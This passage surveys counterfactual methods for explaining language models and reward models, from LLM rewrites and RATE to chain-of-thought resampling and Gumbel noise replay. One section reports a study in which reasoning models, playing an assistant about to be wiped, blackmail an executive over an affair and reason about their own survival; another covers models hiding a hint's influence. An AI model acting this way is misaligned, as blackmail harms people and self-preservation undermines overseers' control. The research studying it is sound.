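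Most of Llama's drop comes from the check that determines when to stop editing. When RoBERTa was used for this check, the flip rate on RoBERTa was 89.6% with feedback from BERT and 88.0% with feedback from RoBERTa itself. Selecting among attempts fits the edits to the model used for the selection, even if the generator receives no information about that model.

Another test is to train a new classifier on the edits, using the target labels. If the edits changed the old classifier's answer without changing the meaning, the labels would be wrong and accuracy should fall. With OLMo's edits and SHAP word lists, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 91.3% on film reviews and from 50.1% to 90.3% on counterfactuals written by people, so most of those edits must have changed the meaning as intended. On SNLI premises, accuracy fell from 40.9% to 37.4%. This is weak evidence because both figures are close to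 chance with three possible labels, but it is consistent with many of those edits being mislabelled.

An adversarial edit such as the new rating can still be a good explanation. It misleads only if someone presents it as a case where the classifier understood a change of meaning. Asking a few people to label the edited texts would distinguish adversarial edits from those that change the meaning, and this is practical for a few hundred edits.

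Human labels would also make it possible to use some of the edits that these methods discard. When an edit moved the girl with the scooter indoors, BERT still returned "neutral". A search for flips discards this edit as a failed counterfactual, but it showed that BERT had failed to distinguish inside from outside. An experiment that chose the girl's location in advance as its target attribute would record the result as an effect close to zero.

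## Rewriting one attribute and measuring its effect

A researcher can switch an attribute in many texts by instructing a language model to change that attribute "and nothing else". Keeping the rest of the text unchanged is hard, because language models tend to tidy a text while they rewrite it.

### The average treatment effect

Much of the recent work concerns reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that developers can train the chatbot to produce better ones. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, define the quantity of interest as follows. The target attribute *W* is 1 if an answer has it and 0 if not. For each prompt *X*, imagine two answers, *Y(1)* with the attribute and *Y(0)* without it, that are identical in every other way. With *R* for the reward model's score and *E* for the mean over all texts, the average treatment effect is

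ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

A dataset contains only one answer of each pair. The obvious shortcut is to compare the answers that happen to have the attribute with those that lack it:

naive estimate = (mean score where W = 1) − (mean score where W = 0)

Suppose a reward model ignores sentiment but deducts two points from any review with typos. If 10% of the positive film reviews and 60% of the negative ones contain typos, the average deductions are 0.2 and 1.2 points. A naive comparison of average scores would then suggest that positive sentiment is worth one point, when its true effect is zero. Collecting more reviews would only make this wrong estimate more precise. Length and tone can confound the comparison in the same way.

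Reber and colleagues also separate the effect on texts that have the attribute from the effect on texts that lack it. Making a helpful answer useless may lower its score more than making a useless answer helpful raises it, so a researcher has to decide which average effect is relevant to their question.

### Restaurant reviews edited by people

To build CEBaB, Abraham and colleagues had crowd workers write counterfactual versions of 2,299 restaurant reviews. The workers made the food, service, ambiance or noise level good, bad or unmentioned, expanding the set to 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled each aspect of each text, and five rated the text overall from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the edited aspect had the intended value. The normalised edit distances cluster around 0.28 and 0.77, so changing one attribute often meant rewriting most of a short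 review.

Because people rated both versions, the effect on readers can serve as a comparison for the effect on a model. These are the average changes in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive:

| Aspect | Readers' rating | BERT's rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues call the two sets of figures well aligned, and the order is the same in both. But service affected BERT about 45% more strongly than it affected readers. Part of the gap may come from averaging over different reviews.

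They then used the dataset to test explanation methods. Each method had to predict how a particular edit would change the classifier's output, and its error was the distance between the predicted and actual change. A very simple baseline did best. To estimate the effect of better service on a review that praises the food, it takes another customer's review that praises both and subtracts the output on the first from the output on the second. Only two of the six published methods matched this baseline on any measure.

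### Rewritten reviews and matched reviews

Gat and colleagues used CEBaB to test whether a language model could replace the crowd workers. If restaurants with good service usually have good food too, they prompt the model to improve the service described in a review without changing the description of the food.

Some concepts should not stay fixed, however. Suppose that gender affects a job applicant's education, and education affects the hiring model's output. Holding education fixed measures the direct effect of gender, while letting it change measures the total effect. The instruction to change "nothing else" means holding education fixed, so it is the wrong instruction for a researcher who wants the total effect.

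The alternative to rewriting a review is matching it with an existing one that has the desired value. For their best matching method, Gat and colleagues trained an encoder to place a review close to ChatGPT-written counterfactuals of it and far from versions in which the wrong aspect had changed. The table shows the error averaged over 24 concept changes, five models being explained and three distance measures.

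| Source of the counterfactual | One text | Average of ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T5 trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Best matching method | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Baseline from the CEBaB paper | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the target value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Rewriting clearly outperformed matching, and the small T5 model outperformed ChatGPT because it was trained on the same kind of human edits that the test uses as its standard. Matching is up to 1,000 times faster than rewriting, but its quality depends on the pool of candidates. When the pool included the human edits, the best matching method's error fell to 0.09.

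Averaging over ten texts helped every method, even random matching. Different rewrites contain different accidental changes, and these partly cancel out. A change that all the rewrites share, such as corrected spelling, remains in the average.

In a second test, Gat and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite tweets to suggest a different age, gender or job for the writer. The error was 0.39, compared with 0.59 for the best matching method. But GPT-4 had written the reference tweets, so ChatGPT may have done well partly because the two OpenAI models are similar.

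Gat and colleagues also propose a minimum standard for explanations, called order-faithfulness. A method meets it if it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger true effect. They prove that approximate counterfactuals meet this standard and that a method based only on correlations will fail it in some situations. The proof depends on the explained model having the same average output on the approximations as on true counterfactuals. A generator that always fixes typos breaks that condition if typos affect the explained model's output.

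### A test against known effects

Human edits are also approximate, since nobody knows what the customer would have written after a better meal. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by inventing the process that produces the texts. For job applications, they wrote equations in which, for example, gender influences education. They then drew values for every concept and had GPT-4o turn them into a personal statement, using a fixed persona, a fixed template and a temperature of zero.

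Each counterfactual is produced by changing one concept, recalculating the concepts that depend on it, and having GPT-4o rewrite the statement with the same persona, template and random draws. The reference effect is the difference between the outputs of the model being explained on the two statements. Two further datasets cover interviews with nurses about workplace violence and forum posts describing symptoms. The texts average more than 300 words.

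The earlier result reversed on these datasets. LLM-written edits had an average error of 0.55, compared with 0.34 for the best matching method. The edits scored 0.49 at putting pairs of effects in the right order and the matching method scored 0.74, where random guessing would score about 0.5.

Toker and colleagues suggest that LLMs did well on CEBaB because they edit as people do, by changing a few words of a short review. This similarity is no advantage when the references are produced by a different process. The explanation is plausible, but two features of the test also help matching. First, the candidate texts come from the same equations and the same writer as the references. Second, the best matching method measures similarity with a classifier trained on the label that the explained models predict. When the explained model was DeBERTa, which was also trained on that label, the error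 was 0.16 for matching and 0.50 for rewriting. For GPT-4o, which was not trained on it, the errors were 0.48 for matching and 0.58 for rewriting.

The choice therefore depends on the available data. Matching looks better for a classifier with a large labelled dataset from the same source, but the case for it is weaker for a general-purpose chatbot.

The same texts show how strongly each model reacts to demographic details. On job applications, GPT-4o responded less to race, gender and age than the equations would justify, which Toker and colleagues attribute to training against bias. In the nurse interviews, however, changing race affected GPT-4o's output more than that of any of the other four models.

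### Rewriting twice

In these experiments, any accidental change made by the generator goes straight into the estimated effect. Reber and colleagues write the rewrite error as

ε = R(x, Re(y, w)) − R(x, y(w))

where *Re(y, w)* is the answer *y* after a language model has rewritten it to give the attribute the value *w*, and *y(w)* is the perfect counterfactual. Nobody has the perfect counterfactual, so nobody can measure ε and subtract it.

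Their method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator), instead rewrites the rewrite, changing the attribute back to its original value. It then compares the two rewritten texts and leaves the original out:

δ = R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0)) if the original has the attribute

δ = R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it does not

The estimate of the ATE is the average of δ over all texts.

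One example tests whether starting a film review with a vowel changes the score a reward model gives it, which it presumably does not. The original review starts with a vowel and is full of typos, beginning "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr".

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite ("Great to see some of…") | no | no | −5.6 |
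| Rewrite of the rewrite ("It was great to see…") | yes | no | −5.6 |

GPT-4o corrected the spelling without being asked. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which makes it look as if opening vowels lower the reward. Comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

Another review begins "My girlfriend once brought around The Zombie Chronicles". To make it start with a vowel, GPT-4o changed *My girlfriend* to *An ex-girlfriend*, and the second rewrite has *My ex-girlfriend*. The relationship has ended in both rewrites, so this change does not affect the comparison between them.

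### The two assumptions

Reber and colleagues divide a text into the target attribute *W*, the features *Z* that rewriting never changes (such as the topic), and the features *ξ* that it may change (such as spelling). They prove that RATE gives the correct average effect under two assumptions.

1. The changeable features of a rewritten text come from the same distribution whichever way the rewrite goes. GPT-4o may fix typos always or only sometimes, but it must do so equally often when adding the attribute and when removing it.
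2. The score is a sum of two parts, R = A(W, Z) + B(ξ), both of which may also depend on the prompt. A typo then costs the same number of points in a text with the attribute as in one without it.

Take an original with the attribute. If ξ₁ stands for the changeable features after the first rewrite and ξ₂ for those after the second, then

δ = [A(1, Z) + B(ξ₂)] − [A(0, Z) + B(ξ₁)]

Under the first assumption, B(ξ₁) and B(ξ₂) have the same mean, so they cancel on average and leave A(1, Z) − A(0, Z), the effect of the attribute. With a single rewrite, the first bracket contains B(ξ), the term for the original's spelling, which no other term cancels.

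The formulas also give the size of the remaining error. Suppose half the reviews start with a vowel, only those contain typos, and typos lower a review's score by two points. The naive estimate is −2. A single rewrite gives −2 for the reviews with typos and 0 for the others, for an average of −1. The single rewrite therefore removes only half of the confounding, and the second rewrite removes the rest.

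### Experiments with vowels and length

To test this on real rewrites, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that started with a vowel and gradually increased the share of misspelled words. The naive and single-rewrite estimates became steadily more negative, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

A second experiment measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, an effect that should be close to zero. It used several sets of about 9,000 reviews. The first had equal numbers of long and short reviews for each sentiment, and in the last, every positive review was long and every negative one short. As the correlation between length and sentiment increased, the naive estimate rose sharply. The single-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero but drifted downwards, and RATE's estimate did not change.

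In a third experiment, which measured the effect of helpfulness, the estimates from both rewriting methods were nearly constant, while the naive estimate varied. Most of the benefit in the last two experiments therefore came from the first rewrite. The second rewrite made a large difference in the typo experiment, where Reber and colleagues had deliberately added an error that GPT-4o reliably corrects.

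### Length bias in reward models

When Reber and colleagues applied RATE to several leading reward models, the estimated effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much smaller than the naive estimates, and the effect of sentiment was larger. They conclude that the often-reported bias towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons. In ordinary data, longer answers also tend to differ in other ways that may justify a higher reward.

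NCSOFT developed one of the models to correct several biases of an earlier model, FsfairX, including its preference for length. RATE suggests that the improvement was smaller than it first appeared, and that the new model may penalise complexity as a side effect.

Nobody knows the true effects for these models, so the evidence for the new figures comes from the controlled experiments. The figures also measure the effect of changing length by having GPT-4o pad or condense an existing answer. A person who writes a longer answer may add different material.

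Producing both rewrites for 25,000 film reviews cost about $60, or roughly a quarter of a cent per review. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 per human revision, and at that rate one human edit of each review would cost more than $16,000.

### When the errors do not cancel

Suppose the target attribute is formality. A generator that makes a text formal will correct its typos, and one that makes it informal may add some. Suppose also that the reward model deducts two points for typos and does not score formality. Every formal version scores 0 and every informal version scores −2, so RATE gives formality an effect of +2 instead of 0. A third or fourth rewrite would repeat the error. The first assumption fails because the accidental change depends on the direction of the rewrite.

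Reber and colleagues propose checking for uncancelled errors by changing the correlations in the dataset and seeing whether the estimate changes. In this invented case, the estimate would stay at +2 for any dataset, so the check would miss the error. A researcher who counts typos as part of informality would not consider it an error, which is a reason to define the attribute before measuring it.

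Other habits of the generator may depend on the direction of the rewrite. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how language models rewrite arguments, warns that the models' tendency towards a positive tone could turn an argument against something into one in favour. A generator with this tendency might make a negative review thoroughly positive, but a positive review only mildly negative.

The second assumption can fail even if the first holds. For example, a reward model might give three extra points for politeness in clean text but only one in text full of typos. If the dataset consists of messages full of typos and the generator always fixes them, RATE compares only clean texts and estimates the effect of politeness as three points instead of one.

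The real rewrites that Reber and colleagues print include a more serious failure. Asked to make a summary of treatment options for anxiety unhelpful, GPT-4o returned "There are pills and talking." Asked to make that helpful again, it could not recover the summary and instead offered to answer questions about pills. The original and the two rewrites scored 0.164, 0.047 and 0.040, respectively. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an estimated effect of helpfulness of 0.117 in this case, while RATE, which compares the two rewrites, gives −0.007.

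Seven of the eight randomly chosen examples for helpfulness began as helpful answers. Averaged over these seven, the single-rewrite effect is 0.038 and the RATE effect is almost exactly zero. Seven texts are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that RATE underestimates the effect of any attribute that a generator can remove more easily than restore. This may explain some of the gap between RATE's low estimate for helpfulness and the naive estimate.

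Sometimes the attribute does not apply to the text. For example, after its sentiment was changed twice, a neutral question about folding clothes became one about whether they should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues read samples to find such cases, and use only datasets in which the attribute applies to every text.

A researcher can also try to bound the effect of these errors instead of cancelling them. *VoirDire* (2026) uses rewrites to learn how LLM judges react to features that should not affect their verdicts. It proves that the error in the learned pattern is at most 2ρ/λ, where ρ bounds the combined effect of noise and faulty rewrites and λ is the strength of the intended signal. If ρ is a tenth of λ, the error is at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewrites can therefore be somewhat faulty, as long as the intended change has a much larger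 effect than the accidental ones.

Keeping ρ small requires checking the rewrites, and language models do this unreliably. In *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), four LLM judges were more likely to miss a change from "often" to "always" when it was part of a broader rewrite. Rewording may also change a reward model's score even when the meaning stays the same, as *reWordBench* (2025) found.

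### Training reward models on rewrites

A developer who finds that a reward model responds to the wrong attribute can use rewrites to retrain it. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Crome. An LLM first lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites existing answers to make one of these attributes better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

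Training uses a standard formula for preferences between two answers to a question *Q*:

P(A₁ preferred to A₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(Q, A₁) − s(Q, A₂))))

where *s* is the reward model's score. For a pair that differs in accuracy, training pushes this probability towards 1 for the more accurate answer.

As usual, the rewrites change more than the target attribute, so the more accurate answer may also be longer. To stop the reward model from learning to prefer length, Crome pairs the same two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answer is useful there, so the training target is 0.5, which requires equal scores and penalizes any preference for the longer answer. The developer doesn't have to list the irrelevant features in advance.

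On RewardBench, a common test of reward models, Crome raised average accuracy by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. These results show that imperfect rewrites can be good training material, but not that they would give accurate effect sizes, because the tie labels correct the reward model's behaviour without measuring how much each rewrite changed.

### Changing the representation instead of the words

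Some attributes can't be changed cleanly by editing the text. Replacing *he* with *she* in a biography leaves in any mention of a men's college or a career typical of men, and no instruction settles how much of a life story should change with the person's gender. In *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024) change the list of numbers BERT uses to represent the text and leave the words as they are.

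They split this vector *x* into two parts. One part, x∥, contains everything that a linear formula could use to predict the attribute. For an attribute with *k* values it has only k − 1 dimensions, so for a binary gender label it is a single direction among hundreds. The other part, x⊥, stays as it is. To switch the attribute to the value *z*, they replace the first part with

x∥ ← W(z) x⊥ + b(z)

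The matrix *W(z)* and the vector *b(z)* come from a regression on real texts that have the value *z*. The method estimates the usual gender component in women's biographies that otherwise resemble this one, and inserts that estimate. The classifier then runs on the altered vector.

This method takes very little computation, needs no text generator, and can switch an attribute that no edit to the text could isolate. Lemberger and Saillenfest applied it to a classifier that predicts occupations from biographies, switching the gender attribute of men's biographies to female. Of the biographies that the classifier then correctly labelled "interior designer", it had labelled 38% "architect" before the switch.

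On CEBaB, the method estimated that better food adds 2.15 stars, compared with 1.83 using the human edits. For service, the estimates were 2.02 and 1.36. The method's error for individual reviews was 0.71, compared with 0.81 for the matched-review baseline, but it was slightly worse than the baseline at predicting the direction of the effects.

Accuracy fell when the attribute and the label were correlated in the training data. On synthetic sentences about people's moods, the classifier gave the altered vector the same label as an actually edited sentence in 83% of cases, but this dropped to 72% when the training data linked joy to women, the kind of bias an auditor would look for. The method also assumes that the attribute is encoded linearly, so any information about gender that is not encoded linearly remains in x⊥.

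Changing the explained model's internal vectors requires access to them, which rules out most commercial chatbots. It also produces no text, so nobody can read the counterfactual to check whether something else changed. A reader can check a rewritten review and notice, for example, that the typos have also been removed.

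## Generating counterfactuals by continuing a text

A generator that rewrites a finished review can change any word in it. GPT-4o, for example, corrected typos it had not been asked to fix. Another way to make a counterfactual is to keep the beginning of a text, change or drop the next part, and let a language model continue from there. The text before the change stays the same, but everything after it may differ. The new words fit their context because the model generates them from that context.

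The method suits text that the explained model wrote itself, especially the output of reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer. To test whether a sentence in the chain mattered, a researcher removes it and has the same model continue from that point. Because the explained model writes the counterfactual itself, the text doesn't contain patterns introduced by a second model.

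### Resampling a chain of thought

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, resampled chains of thought from a scenario that Anthropic researchers had designed. The model plays Alex, an email assistant at a consulting firm. Alex learns from emails that the firm will wipe it at 5 pm and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. Models sometimes respond by threatening to expose him. Macar and colleagues collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four open reasoning models, including a version of DeepSeek-R1. They generated 100 continuations per sentence and used GPT-4.1-mini to sort the final responses into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

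To measure the importance of sentence *Sᵢ*, they compare two sets of continuations. One set keeps the sentence. The other starts just before it, so the model writes a new sentence *Tᵢ* in its place. With *A* for the category of the final response,

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A | Sᵢ) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)), which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose 80% of continuations end in blackmail with the original sentence and 60% with a different sentence in its place. If blackmail and no blackmail are the only outcomes, the importance is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.10.

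Many replacements only reword the original. If the sentence was *Kyle's affair gives me leverage*, the model may write *I could use what I know about Kyle*, and we then can't learn from the outcome what removing the idea would do. The condition Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ excludes such samples. A small model turns both sentences into embeddings, and the sample counts only if their cosine similarity (how closely they point in the same direction) is below the median. Because this cut-off is relative, it might not fall where the meaning changes.

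A chain of 100 sentences needs 10,000 continuations, and Macar and colleagues name the amount of computation as the method's main limitation. When they studied how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a job applicant, they therefore generated 500 chains for each version of a résumé, resampled only once from each sentence, and averaged the effects over clusters of similar sentences. One of the most influential sentences was a reminder that the question was only whether to interview the applicant. Across eight résumés, it raised the share of "yes" answers by 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

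The same experiment shows that counting how often a sentence appears with an answer is not enough to measure the sentence's effect. Chains that contain "Therefore, the answer is no" end in "no" 99% of the time, but the sentence has almost no effect because the preceding text has already determined the answer.

### The direction and size of an effect

In the blackmail example, a sentence that raises the blackmail rate from 60% to 80% has an importance of 0.10, and one that lowers it from 80% to 60% has an importance of 0.09, so the divergence hardly distinguishes sentences that encourage blackmail from those that deter it. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) make this objection and two others in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. The score also rises when probability moves between outcomes that are irrelevant to the question, such as from a professional appeal to acceptance when the question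 is about blackmail. And it is unstable when the model nearly always writes the same sentence, because few samples then differ enough in meaning to pass the filter.

They propose a signed measure from reinforcement learning, the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

*V(s)* is the probability of reaching the original final answer from the text *s*, and *Q(s, a)* is the same probability after adding the step *a*. If half of the 100 continuations in the example repeat the original idea and the other half replace it, *V* is (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7 and the advantage, *Q* − *V*, is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. The advantage is smaller than the 0.2 difference between keeping and losing the idea because *V* includes the continuations that repeat the idea.

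In one chain of thought about a geometry problem, the model twice checks for a possible error. The first check, of the problem setup, doesn't change the probability of its final answer, but the second, of one point's coordinates, raises it from about 52% to 94%. The two sentences look alike, and Du and colleagues found that language models did poorly when prompted to identify the important steps from the text alone. The best model scored about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements. This is a good reason to use the extra compute that resampling requires.

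With 50 continuations per step, an estimate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 10 points. Du and colleagues therefore pool neighbouring steps and look for lasting jumps of more than 10 points. In maths solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, about 2% of steps qualified. A step with no advantage may still be logically necessary. For example, if the model would have worked out the same sum in any continuation, writing it down doesn't change the probabilities, even though a wrong sum would have made the answer wrong.

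### Removed ideas that reappear

Deleting a sentence does not delete the idea. A model that loses *Kyle's affair gives me leverage* may write something else at that point and return to the affair three sentences later, and the measured effect will then be close to zero. Macar and colleagues respond by repeating the removal. Their program searches the new continuation for the sentence most similar to the one it removed. If the similarity is above the cut-off, the program resamples from there and searches again. The number of rounds until the idea stays away is the sentence's resilience. They then recalculate the importance using only continuations in which the idea never returns:

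importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A | Sᵢ) ]

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after one to four rounds. Their importance++ was only 0.001 to 0.003. With two outcomes, that corresponds to the blackmail rate moving from 80% to about 78%. Sentences that formulate a plan had a larger effect. The original importance score differed little between the categories.

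Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival are closer to rationalisations than to causes. However, the email about the wipe, which is the source of the motive, stays in the prompt throughout, so the experiment tests only the effect of stating the motive. They also caution that the model's internal representations may not match what it writes.

The high score for plans is harder to interpret. A chain of thought that never again mentions threatening Kyle is very unlikely to end in a threat to him, so keeping only those continuations selects against blackmail almost by definition. The result for self-preservation is more reliable. If chains that end in blackmail tend to mention survival more often, the same selection would exaggerate the effect of self-preservation sentences, but the measured effect was still tiny.

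### On-policy and off-policy replacements

A researcher may also want to insert an idea, for example to learn whether doubt would prevent the blackmail. The easy way is to write *Actually, I'm not sure about this* into the chain of thought and let the model continue. Macar and colleagues call such an edit off-policy if the model would not plausibly have written the sentence at that point. To make an on-policy edit, which uses a sentence the model could have produced there, they sample many possible next sentences from the model and keep those whose embeddings are close to the intended meaning.

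They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns, possible consequences and three similar ideas. They then classified the text immediately around each insertion by whether the model continued as before, acknowledged the sentence without changing its plan, or changed its plan.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: acknowledged | Blackmail: plan changed | Maths: no effect |
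| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% | 32.3% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as off-policy edits. Most of the difference came from the model acknowledging the resampled sentences more often, and plan changes rose by only 3 to 5 percentage points. The two kinds of edit differed more in their effect on the final decision. Off-policy edits changed blackmail rates little, while resampled sentences in some cases eliminated the blackmail. Choosing the edit positions at random gave a similar pattern.

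The order for local effects was reversed on the maths problems, where the model ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least. Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction in mathematics depends less on its context. So on-policy text does not always produce stronger reactions, and a handwritten edit may be adequate if any reader would understand it on its own.

### What selection brings in

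The probabilities a language model assigns to continuations depend only on the preceding text, so they are the same whether a researcher typed a sentence or the model sampled it. The advantage of on-policy sentences must therefore come from their wording, and choosing sentences by meaning does not control other features of that wording.

In one chain of thought, the model speculates that Kyle's lover might have his passcode. The resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" rejects this idea, while the handwritten equivalent, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", could refer to anything. Resampled sentences may work better because they are more specific, and some may also begin a new plan. A fairer comparison would use handwritten sentences that are equally specific and equally long.

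The same example also shows that a single continuation proves little. After "However, that's speculative", one continuation moved on to another email without any response to the doubt, while another dropped the idea and raised the option of writing to the board.

Selection also affects an experiment by Macar and colleagues, who gave a version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. For 40 questions on which the hint worked, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first *i* sentences of the chain, and generated 100 continuations for each *i*. As *i* increased, the share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually. They interpret this as a bias that accumulates over many small decisions.

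But they had chosen these chains because they ended in the hinted answer. Keeping more of any chain makes its final answer more likely, with or without a hint. The right comparison would be with chains that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. Better evidence comes from their full collection of chains, in which the word "Wait", a typical sign that a model is reconsidering, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

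Du and colleagues left the hint in the prompt and got a rather different result. In moral judgements by Qwen3-1.7B, 58% of the chains of thought contained at least one step that clearly changed the probability of the answer, compared with 15% when the prompt included a hint. The two results are compatible. The answer is often nearly certain before the reasoning starts if the hint is present, but after the hint is removed, it can affect the answer only through the sentences it influenced.

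### Why a fresh continuation is not the same text with one change

Resampling shows how a change affects the probabilities of many outcomes, but not how one particular text would have turned out, because each continuation also involves new random draws. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a model that names blue as its favourite colour and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. If a researcher changes *blue* to *purple* and resamples, the model might thank the user for asking. But it might have done that after *blue* as well, so the difference between the texts can't be attributed to the colour. If the researcher reuses the original random draws, the model might instead add that purple is the colour of lavender.

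A run that starts in the middle of the answer has to use the same randomness at each position as the original run. Reusing the random seed alone doesn't achieve this, because the generator would restart its fixed sequence and use the numbers from the original's first words for later words. The program also needs a rule for how the randomness selects a word when the probabilities have changed.

### The Gumbel-max formula

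Chatzi and colleagues use the Gumbel-max trick, a standard way of drawing from a softmax distribution. For each word *w* in the vocabulary, the program draws a random number *u(w)* from a bell-like but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution, adds it to the word's logit *z(w)*, and picks the word with the highest total:

next word = argmax over w of [ z(w) + u(w) ]

This selects each word with its softmax probability. All the randomness is in the numbers *u*, so a program can store them, change something earlier in the text, and run the model again with the same numbers.

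Take a vocabulary of three words to follow *The plot is thin but the acting is truly*. Changing *but* to *and* alters their logits, while the noise stays the same:

| | wonderful | good | dreadful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Original logits | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Original totals | **2.1** | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Changed logits | 1 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Changed totals | 1.1 | **1.7** | 1.4 |

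The original text continues with *wonderful* and its counterfactual with *good*. A fresh sample from the changed logits would give *good* only 47% of the time, *wonderful* 39% of the time and *dreadful* 14% of the time.

The formula also has counterfactual stability, which means the result can switch to another word only if that word's probability has grown by a larger factor than the original word's. If *wonderful* had gone from 60% to 70% and *good*, the only alternative, from 40% to 30%, *wonderful* would have stayed regardless of the noise. A fresh sample would have switched to *good* 30% of the time for reasons unrelated to the change.

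### A captain's name and a person's sex

Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about Captain Lyra, who searches for a golden island and ends up alone and full of regret. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and let the model continue from there. With new noise, the story diverged after a few words. When the model reused the original noise, the next sentence matched the first story, and the plot changed only after that. In this version, Maeve wishes for her lost love to return, and the story ends happily.

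The stored noise is tied to positions in the text, so once the new version is one token longer or shorter, the noise that helped select *island* may apply to the word before or after it. From then on, the two versions share little more than two independent samples would, so we can't conclude from them that the name Maeve leads to happy endings. Replaying the noise is therefore most informative up to the first few differences.

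In their larger test, they replaced one random token in each of thousands of chatbot answers. Continuations with the original noise had a smaller edit distance from the original answer than those with new noise. This also held when the program excluded unlikely words, as many systems do, although stability is then no longer guaranteed.

They also used the method to look for bias. Llama 3 8B generated census records for 114 fictional people, and the program switched each person's sex and let the model continue the record with the same noise. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they became men. Comparing the median incomes of men and women in the original records would have missed this, because they were identical. The total effect of switching sex varied more from person to person than the direct effect, which the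 program measured by keeping occupation and the other details before income unchanged.

### Inferring the noise behind an existing text

Usually nobody has stored the noise. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, show how to draw noise that is consistent with an observed text. The program runs the model over the text and, at each position, does the following:

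1. Draw the observed word's total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by ln Σ exp(z(w)).
2. Draw a total for every other word from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that word's logit and cut off at the observed word's total, so that no other word can win.
3. Subtract the logits from the totals. The remainders are the noise.

Suppose the observed word is *good* and the logits are, as before, 2 for *wonderful*, 1 for *good* and 0 for *dreadful*. The program might draw a total of 2.6 for *good*, then 1.9 for *wonderful* and 0.7 for *dreadful*. Subtracting the logits leaves noise of 1.6 for *good*, −0.1 for *wonderful* and 0.7 for *dreadful*. Another draw would give different noise that also produces *good*. An observed text therefore has a range of possible counterfactuals for each change, while a text with stored noise has exactly one.

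The calculation needs the logits of the whole vocabulary at every position, which rules out most commercial chatbots.

### Side effects of supposedly narrow changes

Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model instead of the text. Developers sometimes edit a model to alter a single fact or behaviour, and ideally the edit would not affect unrelated text. To test this, the researchers had the original model continue the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences, inferred the sampling noise behind each continuation, and used the same noise to generate a continuation from the edited model. If the edit is narrow, the two continuations should be almost identical.

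MEMIT changes a small part of GPT2-XL's weights to give it a new fact, such as that the Louvre is in Rome or that koalas live in New Zealand. Continuations on unrelated subjects still differed from the originals by a normalised edit distance of 10% to 15%, although MEMIT was the most precise method compared. The other methods shifted a model's internal vectors to make it more truthful or to change the gender in its biographies, or trained a model to follow instructions. In one continuation from Llama 3 after instruction training, an Egyptian weightlifter became a squash player.

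These distances overstate how much the edits changed the model's probabilities. One different word near the beginning changes the context of every later word, and the words in the texts may no longer line up by position. Still, replaying the noise rules out new random draws as the reason the texts differ.

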